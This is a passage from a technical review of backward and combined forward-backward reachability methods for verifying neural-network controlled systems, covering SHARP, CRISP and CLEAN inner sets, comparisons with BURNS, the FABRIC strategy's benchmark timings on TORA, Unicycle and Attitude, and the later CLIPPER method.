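Akinwande and colleagues proposed three ways to find a good candidate box for such systems. All three start from an outer box with center c and half-widths r that contains the backward set, and accept a candidate only after a forward analysis certifies it.

SHARP shrinks the outer box around its center:

1. Choose a factor ρⱼ between 0 and 1 for each state variable and form the box c ± (ρ₁r₁, …, ρₙrₙ).
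2. Compute an outer approximation of its forward image and test whether it lies inside the target.
3. Adjust the factors by a line search for the largest sum of log ρⱼ that passes the test, which is equivalent to the largest volume.

An earlier description by Akinwande and colleagues used one common factor for all the variables. The line search resembles golden-section search, which they say typically needs fewer forward tests than binary search. This is doubtful for a single factor and a yes-or-no test, because binary search narrows an interval to 1% of its length in seven tests, while golden-section search takes ten. SHARP also cannot move the center, so it finds nothing if the center of the outer box is not in the must-set.

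CRISP uses samples to propose a box before it runs the expensive test:

1. Spread sample states evenly over the outer box.
2. Run a forward analysis from each sample and keep those that are certain to end in the target.
3. Find the largest axis-aligned box inside the convex hull of these successes.
4. Test the forward image of this box. If it does not lie inside the target, repeat the procedure with the failed candidate as the new outer box, up to a fixed number of rounds.

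If the must-set has a hole, so that the successes form a ring, their convex hull also covers the hole, and a box through the middle will fail the forward test. CLEAN is intended for these cases. It samples in the same way but keeps the failures, then looks inside the outer box for the largest box that contains none of them. Each failure must lie beyond at least one face of this box, and a MILP selects the face with binary variables. A box in six dimensions has 12 faces, so a thousand failures could require thousands of binary variables. For both CRISP and CLEAN, a tool can also sample the candidate again and shrink it until no failures remain before running the forward test.

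The scalar system with disturbance shows the difference. Its goal is [0, 1], the one-step must-set is [0.2, 1.8], and the may-set, which serves as the outer box, is [−0.1, 2.2]. Suppose CRISP and CLEAN each use 11 evenly spaced samples, including the two ends. Their first candidates, and SHARP's final result, are:

| Method | Candidate | Forward image | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHARP | [0.3, 1.8] | [0.05, 1] | yes |
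| CRISP | [0.36, 1.74] | [0.08, 0.97] | yes |
| CLEAN | between 0.13 and 1.97 | about [−0.035, 1.085] | no |

SHARP leaves out the states from 0.2 to 0.3 because its interval has to stay centered at 1.05. CRISP stops at the outermost sampled successes, so it leaves out the states between them and the edge of the must-set. CLEAN extends to the nearest sampled failures, which lie outside the must-set, so it has to try again with a smaller interval. In higher dimensions the samples are further apart, and a box that contains no sampled failures can still contain many untested states that fail.

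In the reported experiments, CRISP and CLEAN maximise the sum of the box's half-widths rather than its volume. This keeps the optimisation simple but can favour long, thin boxes. In a right triangle with sides of length 4 and 1 along the axes, the largest box has width 2, height 0.5 and area 1, but the box with the largest sum of half-widths has width 4 and height 0. Maximising the product of the half-widths would avoid this but leads to a harder class of optimisation problem. Maximising the sum may account for some of the small volumes in the benchmark.

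### Five steps back from the goal

The benchmark uses TORA, Unicycle and Attitude with the same controllers as in the comparison of outer sets. Each method computed an inner approximation of the states five steps before the goal. These are the results for the small controllers:

| Benchmark | Measure | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | time | 32.6 s | 6.6 s | 8.5 s | 6.8 s |
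| | volume | 0.000635 | 0.0000185 | 0.000382 | 0.0000024 |
| Unicycle | time | 606 s | 158 s | 137 s | 50 s |
| | volume | none | 0.0059 | 0.0194 | 0.0167 |
| Attitude | time | 558 s | 18,041 s | 5,297 s | 13,828 s |
| | volume | none | 0.00013 | 0.00069 | 0.00041 |

On TORA, BURNS found the largest set but took almost four times as long as CRISP. Its set was 1.7 times as large as CRISP's for the small controller and 1.2 times as large for the large one. On the other two systems, BURNS returned no set with nonzero volume, while all three new methods produced certified sets. Among the new methods, CRISP's set was the largest in five of the six cases, and CLEAN's was the largest for the large Unicycle controller.

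CRISP's volume also varied across the three Unicycle controllers (0.019, 0.034 and 0.0086), while SHARP's stayed at about 0.0059. Since SHARP certified almost the same box each time, the variation may come from how CRISP samples and chooses its candidates rather than from the controllers.

The certified sets are small. The Attitude goal is a box with sides of length 1, so its volume is 1, while CRISP's inner set has a volume of about 0.0007. The difference is less extreme in side length, since a six-dimensional box of that volume has an average side of about 0.3. CRISP's box is still too small to contain the benchmark's initial set, which has a volume of 0.001. On TORA, CRISP's box has almost four times the volume of the initial set, but SHARP's and CLEAN's boxes have less volume than that set.

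Akinwande and colleagues do not estimate the volume of the true must-sets, so the results do not show how much of each set the methods missed. BURNS failed on Attitude, where it had difficulty finding any successful states with up to 50 million samples spread over a domain of volume 592,704. This suggests that the true set may also be small. If it were as large as the goal, about 84 of 50 million samples should have landed in it. If it were the size of CRISP's box, only about one in 17 runs of 50 million samples would be expected to hit it.

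### How far the comparison with BURNS goes

The competing team, Akinwande and colleagues, reimplemented BURNS from its description, and some of the failures may not be inherent in the method. On Attitude, they could not use more samples because they ran out of memory. However, BURNS as described in the preprint draws and tests one state at a time, so it does not need to store rejected states. It could also sample from an outer box, as CRISP does, instead of the whole domain. That would remove most of CRISP's advantage in finding successful states, though solving the MILPs might still be too slow.

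On Unicycle, the time limit is a more likely explanation. The run for the small controller took 606 seconds, just over the 600-second limit for a single solver call. The solver had probably not proved a radius above zero by then. The paper also reports the best of ten attempts for BURNS. If each attempt produced one ball, the comparison leaves out BURNS's main way of covering an irregular set, which is to combine many balls.

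Akinwande and colleagues describe their own sets as certified and those of BURNS as assumed to be certified by construction. BURNS has a soundness proof, so the difference is in how the methods guard against errors in the code. BURNS depends on its MILP being correct, whereas a separate forward test could catch a mistake in the search for a candidate, although that test also depends on a MILP.

All three new methods return a single box, which can fit a must-set poorly. In the earlier example, the vehicle's position p changes by its speed v at each step. If its goal is to be between −1 and 1 after nine steps, the must-set is the slanted strip |p + 9v| ≤ 1. With speeds of up to 30 in either direction, the strip has an area of 120, but the largest axis-aligned box inside it has an area of only 0.11. A polytope from PREMAP could follow the slant. BURNS could cover more of the strip by adding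 balls, but it would need a great many.

### Choosing where the system may start

A small must-set may still be useful when the initial set is not fixed. An operator who can choose where to release a robot needs only one region from which it is certain to reach the goal. Forward analysis can only test a region that has already been chosen, and a failed test gives little indication of where to look next. In the BURNS experiment, the backward sets took minutes to compute, but checking each new starting square against them was almost instant.

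If the robot starts at the center of one of the balls in the set, the ball's radius is also a guaranteed margin for error in its initial position. To use such a set for a complete reach-avoid specification, the analyst still has to remove or rule out starting states whose trajectories cross an obstacle on the way to the goal.

### Backward sets for designing a controller

While the controller is still being designed, there is no finished network whose must-set can be computed. Everett and colleagues recommend backreachable sets for this case. To guarantee that every state in the computed set has some control that leads to the goal, the designer needs an inner approximation of the backreachable set.

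Zhang, Winn and colleagues, in *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability*, consider systems in which part of the control is still free:

x′ = f(x) + Cπ(x) + Bu.

The network π is fixed and may be an existing controller or a learned model of part of the dynamics. The task is to choose the additional control u at each step so that the system reaches the target.

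The algorithm represents the network exactly, with one constrained zonotope (a zonotope whose symbols must satisfy linear equations) for each feasible on/off pattern of its neurons. It replaces f with a linear function near the center of an outer backward set and bounds the error. It shrinks the target by this bound and computes the states from which the linearised system can reach the smaller target. For example, if the target is [0, 1] and the error is at most 0.05, the linearised system has to reach [0.05, 0.95], which guarantees that the real system ends in [0, 1].

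No sequence of controls can reach the target from a starting state outside the outer set. If the state is inside the inner set, at least one sequence reaches the target, and a further optimisation computes one. States in the outer set but not the inner one remain undecided. The number of zonotopes can grow quickly with the number of steps, so Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping only a selection that is spread over the set. Dropping the rest makes the inner set smaller, but it is still a valid inner approximation.

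*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) uses backward sets to train a network. The method starts with a planned trajectory that reaches the goal and avoids the obstacles when there are no disturbances. Working backward from the goal, it computes a zonotope Λₖ around each planned state. Every Λₖ lies outside the obstacles, and from each state in it, some permitted control leads into Λₖ₊₁ under every disturbance. The sets therefore account for both the reach and the avoid requirements.

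The network learns to steer each state in Λₖ toward the center of the next set. Its architecture keeps the control within the permitted limits and reproduces the planned control when the system is exactly on the planned trajectory. The sets also provide training examples of states from which the system can still meet the specification, which are hard to collect for tasks with many constraints.

The sets prove that a suitable control exists, but not that the trained network outputs it. Xu and colleagues assess the network with conformal prediction, which gives a statistical guarantee from sampled runs. In their car-model example, this guarantee is not a proof for every state and disturbance.

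In principle, the same sets could support such a proof. It would be enough to show, for each k, that the network moves every state in Λₖ into Λₖ₊₁ under any disturbance. Each check is a forward analysis over a single step, so errors would not accumulate over the horizon. If a check failed, the designer would also know at which step to retrain the controller or look for a smaller set.

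## Combining forward and backward analysis, 2025 to 2026

A verifier can also split the horizon, running forward from the initial set for some of the steps and backward from the goal or the obstacle for the rest, then comparing the two sets at the step where the runs meet. Shorter runs help because the time needed to solve a symbolic problem can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If every extra step doubled the time, a ten-step problem would take 1,024 units of time, and two five-step problems would take 64 in total.

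A forward tool with a hybrid schedule also shortens the problems, so a combined method needs other advantages. The forward sets can limit the region that the backward search must cover, and an analyst can reuse a backward set for other initial sets.

### Using forward sets to narrow the backward search

Every trajectory that starts in the initial set I is in the forward set R(I, t) at step t. The backward search can therefore use an outer approximation of R(I, t) as its domain, a limit that the obstacle alone does not provide.

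*Verifying Neural Network Controlled Systems by Combining Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses both directions to refine domains in systems with linear dynamics, according to Akinwande and colleagues.

The scalar system with disturbance illustrates the general principle, though not their algorithm. From the initial set [2, 4], the crude tool that bounds the state and the control separately computes the forward sets [−0.1, 3.1] and [−1.75, 3.2]. If the obstacle is [−1.5, −1], the system is safe because the true forward sets contain only positive states. However, the second computed set contains the obstacle, so the forward proof fails.

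The tool can now go one step back from the obstacle and search only within [−0.1, 3.1]. The control there lies between −1.55 and 0, so any state that leads into the obstacle lies between −1.6 and 0.65. Only the part in [−0.1, 0.65] belongs to the forward set. On this smaller interval the control lies between −0.325 and 0, so a state that leads into the obstacle can be at most −0.575. No state in [−0.1, 0.65] satisfies this, which proves that the system avoids the obstacle at step 2. One more backward step proves the same for step 3. If the tool starts from the operating domain [−10, 10] instead, it needs four rounds to find the exact one-step set, [−1.6, −0.9].

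Verifiers for networks alone already mix the two directions. When such a verifier splits a problem on whether a hidden neuron is on, the condition also rules out some inputs, but ordinary bound propagation ignores this. For the halving controller on [−2, 4] without disturbance, the neuron is on when x ≥ 0, and the next state is then 0.5x. Minimising 0.5x over the whole interval gives −1. β-CROWN, a verifier from 2021, adds a penalty for violating the condition and minimises

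0.5x − βx, with β ≥ 0.

The penalty term is zero or negative for every x ≥ 0, so the minimum is a valid lower bound for any β. With β = 0.5, the bound is 0, which is exact. INVPROP applies the same technique to a constraint on the network's output. Akinwande and colleagues count β-CROWN as an implicit combination of forward and backward analysis, and cite a 2022 verifier for job-scheduling networks as an explicit one.

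### The FABRIC strategy

FABRIC stands for Forward and Backward Reachability Integration for Certification. Akinwande and colleagues first described the strategy in a short paper, under the name FaBRe, before finishing their experiments. Underline (2026), a platform for conference recordings, lists it among the presentations at the AAAI conference in Singapore on 21 January. The full paper, with nonlinear benchmarks, followed in March.

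The strategy divides the horizon into T = F + B steps. To prove arrival, it computes an outer approximation of the forward set after F steps and an inner approximation of the goal's must-set B steps before the end. The property holds if

R(I, F) ⊆ must(G, B).

Every trajectory is then in a state at step F from which it is certain to be in the goal B steps later.

To prove safety, the strategy needs outer approximations of the obstacle's may-sets. It combines them into one set,

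U = may(A, 0) ∪ may(A, 1) ∪ … ∪ may(A, B),

and makes two checks: none of the forward sets at steps 0 to F may intersect A, and the forward set at step F may not intersect U. The check against U covers the rest of the horizon, because a trajectory that entered the obstacle s steps after step F would have to be in may(A, s) at step F. (The formula for U in the March paper omits the number of steps, but this is the only reading that makes the proof work.)

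In the scalar system with goal [0, 1] and avoid set [5, 6], the three steps can be split into F = 2 forward steps and B = 1 backward step. After two forward steps, the state is in [0.35, 1.15]. The one-step must-set of the goal is [0.2, 1.8], which contains that interval, so every trajectory is in the goal at step 3. The forward sets [2, 4], [0.9, 2.1] and [0.35, 1.15] do not intersect the avoid set. The last of these also does not intersect U, which consists of [5, 6] and [9.8, 10] within the operating domain, so the system is also safe.

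Other splits of the same three steps also succeed:

| F | B | Forward set | Must-set | Room at the lower end | Room at the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | [2, 4] | [1.4, 6.6] | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 2 | [0.9, 2.1] | [0.6, 3.4] | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1 | [0.35, 1.15] | [0.2, 1.8] | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0 | [0.075, 0.675] | [0, 1] | 0.075 | 0.325 |

With exact sets, the split never changes the result, because the forward set lies inside the must-set if and only if every trajectory is in the goal at step T. The reach test therefore requires all trajectories to be in the goal at the same step, like the plain forward test at the end of the horizon.

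Approximation makes the forward set too large and the must-set too small, so the exact forward set must fit inside the exact must-set with enough margin to cover both errors. In the example, CRISP, the sampling method that FABRIC uses for inner sets, returned [0.36, 1.74] instead of [0.2, 1.8] when run with 11 samples. This set leaves out the states between 0.35 and 0.36, so the test for F = 2 would fail, although forward analysis alone proves arrival.

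The January definition used must-sets for both the goal and the obstacle, so it could miss unsafe states. The March paper corrects this. It also specifies which forward sets the tool must compare with A and which with U, whereas the January text required only that the forward and backward sets be disjoint "for all" steps.

### Why the backward part is short

Forward and backward steps both solve a MILP that contains the encoded network, the enclosures of the dynamics and the equation that links a state to its successor. The forward MILP restricts the current state to the box from the previous step, while the backward MILP allows the whole operating domain and requires the next state to lie in the target. The backward MILP is harder to solve because more neurons can be either on or off over the larger region. DRiPy, the method that computes the outer sets, repeats the backward computation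 for up to ten rounds. Proofs of arrival also need forward runs to certify the candidate boxes.

For these reasons, Akinwande and colleagues expected a backward step to take more computation than a forward one and used forward analysis for at least three quarters of each horizon. They used 15 forward and 5 backward steps for TORA, 47 and 3 for the Unicycle car, and 8 and 2 for the Attitude aircraft model.

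Their measurements only partly support this expectation. On TORA, computing an outer set five steps back took 5.2 seconds for the small controller, whereas all 20 forward steps took 2.0 seconds. On the car with the small controller, five backward steps took 1,898 seconds, longer than the 1,303 seconds for all 50 forward steps. With the medium controller, five backward steps took only 125 seconds, while forward analysis took 1,158. On Attitude, five backward steps took 1,166 seconds and ten forward steps took 6,980, so a backward step took a third as long on average. These averages can mislead because the time for a symbolic problem is not spread evenly over its steps. Computing inner sets on Attitude was much slower, and CRISP took 5,297 seconds for five steps.

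### Times compared with forward analysis alone

The main experiment compared FABRIC with OvertPoly, the forward MILP method that FABRIC also uses for its forward analysis. It used the small, medium and large controllers from the tests of backward sets. A single OvertPoly run checks both the goal and the obstacle. FABRIC needs a separate run for each, so the last column compares the total time of its two runs with the time of the OvertPoly run. All times are in seconds.

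| System | Controller | Forward alone | FABRIC, reach | FABRIC, avoid | Both FABRIC runs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | small | 1.99 | 10.87 | 6.41 | 8.7 times slower |
| | medium | 2.21 | 10.09 | 6.61 | 7.6 times slower |
| | large | 3.29 | 16.70 | 8.92 | 7.8 times slower |
| Unicycle | small | 1,303 | 281 | 292 | 2.3 times faster |
| | medium | 1,158 | 261 | 260 | 2.2 times faster |
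| | large | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 3.7 times faster |
| Attitude | small | 6,980 | 8,365 | 4,001 | 1.8 times slower |
| | medium | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 | 1.9 times slower |
| | large | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 2.1 times slower |

Akinwande and colleagues report speedups on the car of up to 7 times for each property separately, and 2 to 3 times when they account for the single forward run. Summing the running times for the large controller gives a speedup slightly above that range.

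Adding the two run times may overstate FABRIC's total time, because each seems to include the forward steps, which a tool checking both properties would need to compute only once. At best, the combined time would equal that of the slower run. FABRIC would then be 4.4 to 7.2 times as fast as forward analysis on the car, but 4.6 to 5.5 times slower on TORA and 1.2 to 1.5 times slower on Attitude, where the reach run alone takes longer than forward analysis.

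On Attitude, the avoid run was about 1.7 times as fast as forward analysis, which would help an analyst who only needs to prove that the aircraft avoids the unsafe states. The reach run took 3,900 to 6,500 seconds longer than the avoid run. Both runs use the same eight forward steps, so the extra time was spent finding and certifying an inner set only two steps before the goal.

### Where the time on the car went

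The combination saved time for the whole specification only on the car, where just three of the 50 steps were backward. This small change made the analysis several times faster, which suggests that the last forward steps are unusually slow.

The forward-only times almost equal those from the earlier OvertPoly experiments on car controllers of the same sizes. Those experiments divided the 50 steps into five symbolic blocks of ten, so the baseline here probably did the same. FABRIC used four blocks of ten, one block of seven and then three backward steps, and its whole reach run took 281 seconds for the small controller. If the baseline did use five blocks of ten, extending the last block from seven steps to ten added at least 1,022 seconds to the forward-only run, or 78% of its total time. For the large controller, the share is at least 87%.

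A forward-only run could avoid most of this computation by stopping at step 47, enclosing the set in a box and covering the last three steps in a separate block. FABRIC already does something very similar for the reach property. CRISP certifies its inner box by running forward from it for three steps and checking that the result lies in the goal. If the forward box at step 47 lies inside that inner box, the tool could have started the three-step run from the forward box instead. That run should also end in the goal and would normally take no longer. The search for an inner set is then unnecessary for the proof, unless the analyst wants to reuse the set for other initial states.

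For the avoid property, forward and backward analysis are less interchangeable because their approximation errors occur in different places. A forward box after step 47 might overlap the obstacle even though no trajectory enters the obstacle, while the backward box around the may-set does not intersect the forward set. The reverse can also happen. But the experiment has no forward-only run that ends with a seven-step block and a three-step block, so it doesn't separate the benefit of working backward from the benefit of a shorter last block.

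The March paper does not specify whether the baseline for the aircraft analyzed all ten steps as one symbolic problem. If it did, some of the saving on the avoid property may come from reducing that problem to eight steps.

The forward sets could also speed up the backward analysis. As described, FABRIC starts its backward search from the full operating domain. Starting the avoid test from the forward box at step F would give the solver a much smaller region to search, and the property would follow if no state in that box could enter the obstacle within B steps. The result would hold only for that initial set, whereas searching the full domain yields a backward set that the analyst can reuse.

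### Whether the systems passed

The comparison gives running times but does not report whether each test succeeded. For TORA, the reach test cannot succeed with the equations and sets as printed. The control changes only the fourth state variable. It affects the cart's position x₁ and velocity x₂ only through the term 0.1·sin(x₃), and apart from that the cart oscillates by itself:

next x₁ = x₁ + 0.1·x₂,

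next x₂ = x₂ + 0.1·(−x₁ + 0.1·sin(x₃)).

The position starts between 0.6 and 0.7, and the velocity between −0.7 and −0.6. Since the sine stays between −1 and 1, the equations limit the position at step 20 to between about −1.17 and −0.73, whatever the controller does. This is outside the goal, which requires a position between 0.5 and 1.5. The system is not in the goal at any earlier step either, because at first the position is in range but the velocity is too negative, and by the time the velocity is in range, the position has become negative.

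The avoid property, in contrast, holds for every controller, because the cart's position and velocity cannot both come within 0.2 of zero in 20 steps. These calculations leave out disturbances, for which the paper gives no values on TORA. The printed goal may be a misprint. If it is correct, the times for the TORA reach runs are how long the tool took to fail.

There is a similar doubt about the baseline for the car. Earlier OvertPoly runs had nearly the same times as the baseline, but their final forward sets were too large to prove that the car arrives, and would not fit inside the FABRIC benchmark's goal box either. If these are the same runs, forward analysis did not prove arrival. A proof from the combined analysis would then be more valuable than a faster time, but the paper does not give the sets at step 47 that would show whether FABRIC found one.

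### Branching trajectories and the choice of F and B

The benchmarks also omit the case that most favors backward analysis, where trajectories branch around an obstacle, as in the ground-robot experiment that Rober and colleagues repeated.

FABRIC's forward analysis encloses all the branches in one box, so whether it could certify this robot depends on the step at which the forward and backward analyses meet. If forward analysis covers three quarters of the nine-step horizon, it runs for at least seven steps. According to the vector field that the network imitates, robots that start just above and just below the axis at a horizontal position of −5 are at about −0.86 after seven steps, on opposite sides of the obstacle. Any box that contains both also contains the point (−0.86, 0), which is inside the obstacle, so the avoid test fails. After three steps, the two robots are at −3.34 and the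 forward box is still well clear of the obstacle. Six backward steps could then complete the proof, provided the backward sets stay as close to the obstacle as they did in the original experiment.

The best split therefore depends on the shape of the trajectories and the time per step. Akinwande and colleagues set F and B by hand for each system and leave automatic selection to future work. They report only one split per system, so their results do not show how sensitive the times are to this choice. A simple rule would be to extend whichever side took less time on its last step until the two sides together cover the horizon. For the robot, a tool would also have to stop the forward side before its box reached the obstacle.

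### The baseline and a newer forward method

OvertPoly is the team's own earlier tool, and the team regards it as the state of the art among combinatorial forward methods. The comparison shows what backward steps add to OvertPoly, but OvertPoly is not the fastest tool for the car benchmark. In the team's later timings on the competition version, it took 3,941 seconds and CORA took 13, so a speedup of 2 to 4 times would still leave it far slower. The two experiments used different controllers, so their times are not directly comparable.

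In September 2026, three of the four researchers behind FABRIC returned to forward analysis with CLIPPER. They argued that MILP encodings do not scale to large networks, a problem that affects both the forward and backward analyses in FABRIC. Akinwande and colleagues keep the polyhedral enclosures but replace the many flat pieces of each one with one affine lower bound and one affine upper bound. For a chosen slope a, the upper bound on a function is a·x + b, where b is the largest value of U(p) − a·p over the grid points p, and U(p) is the enclosure's upper bound at p.

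For x² on [0, 2] with grid points 0, 1 and 2, the upper values are 0, 1 and 4. A slope of 2 gives the intercept b = 0 and the upper bound 2x, which is 1 too high at x = 1. If the tool splits the interval at 1, it can use the bounds x and 3x − 2 on the two halves, which together are as tight as the original enclosure. The tool can adjust the slopes by gradient methods and needs no binary variables, so a graphics card can process many pieces in parallel.

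These bounds do not depend on the direction of the analysis, so a backward method could in principle combine them with a penalty for missing the target, as INVPROP does for linear dynamics. It could then compute outer backward sets of nonlinear systems without solving a MILP.
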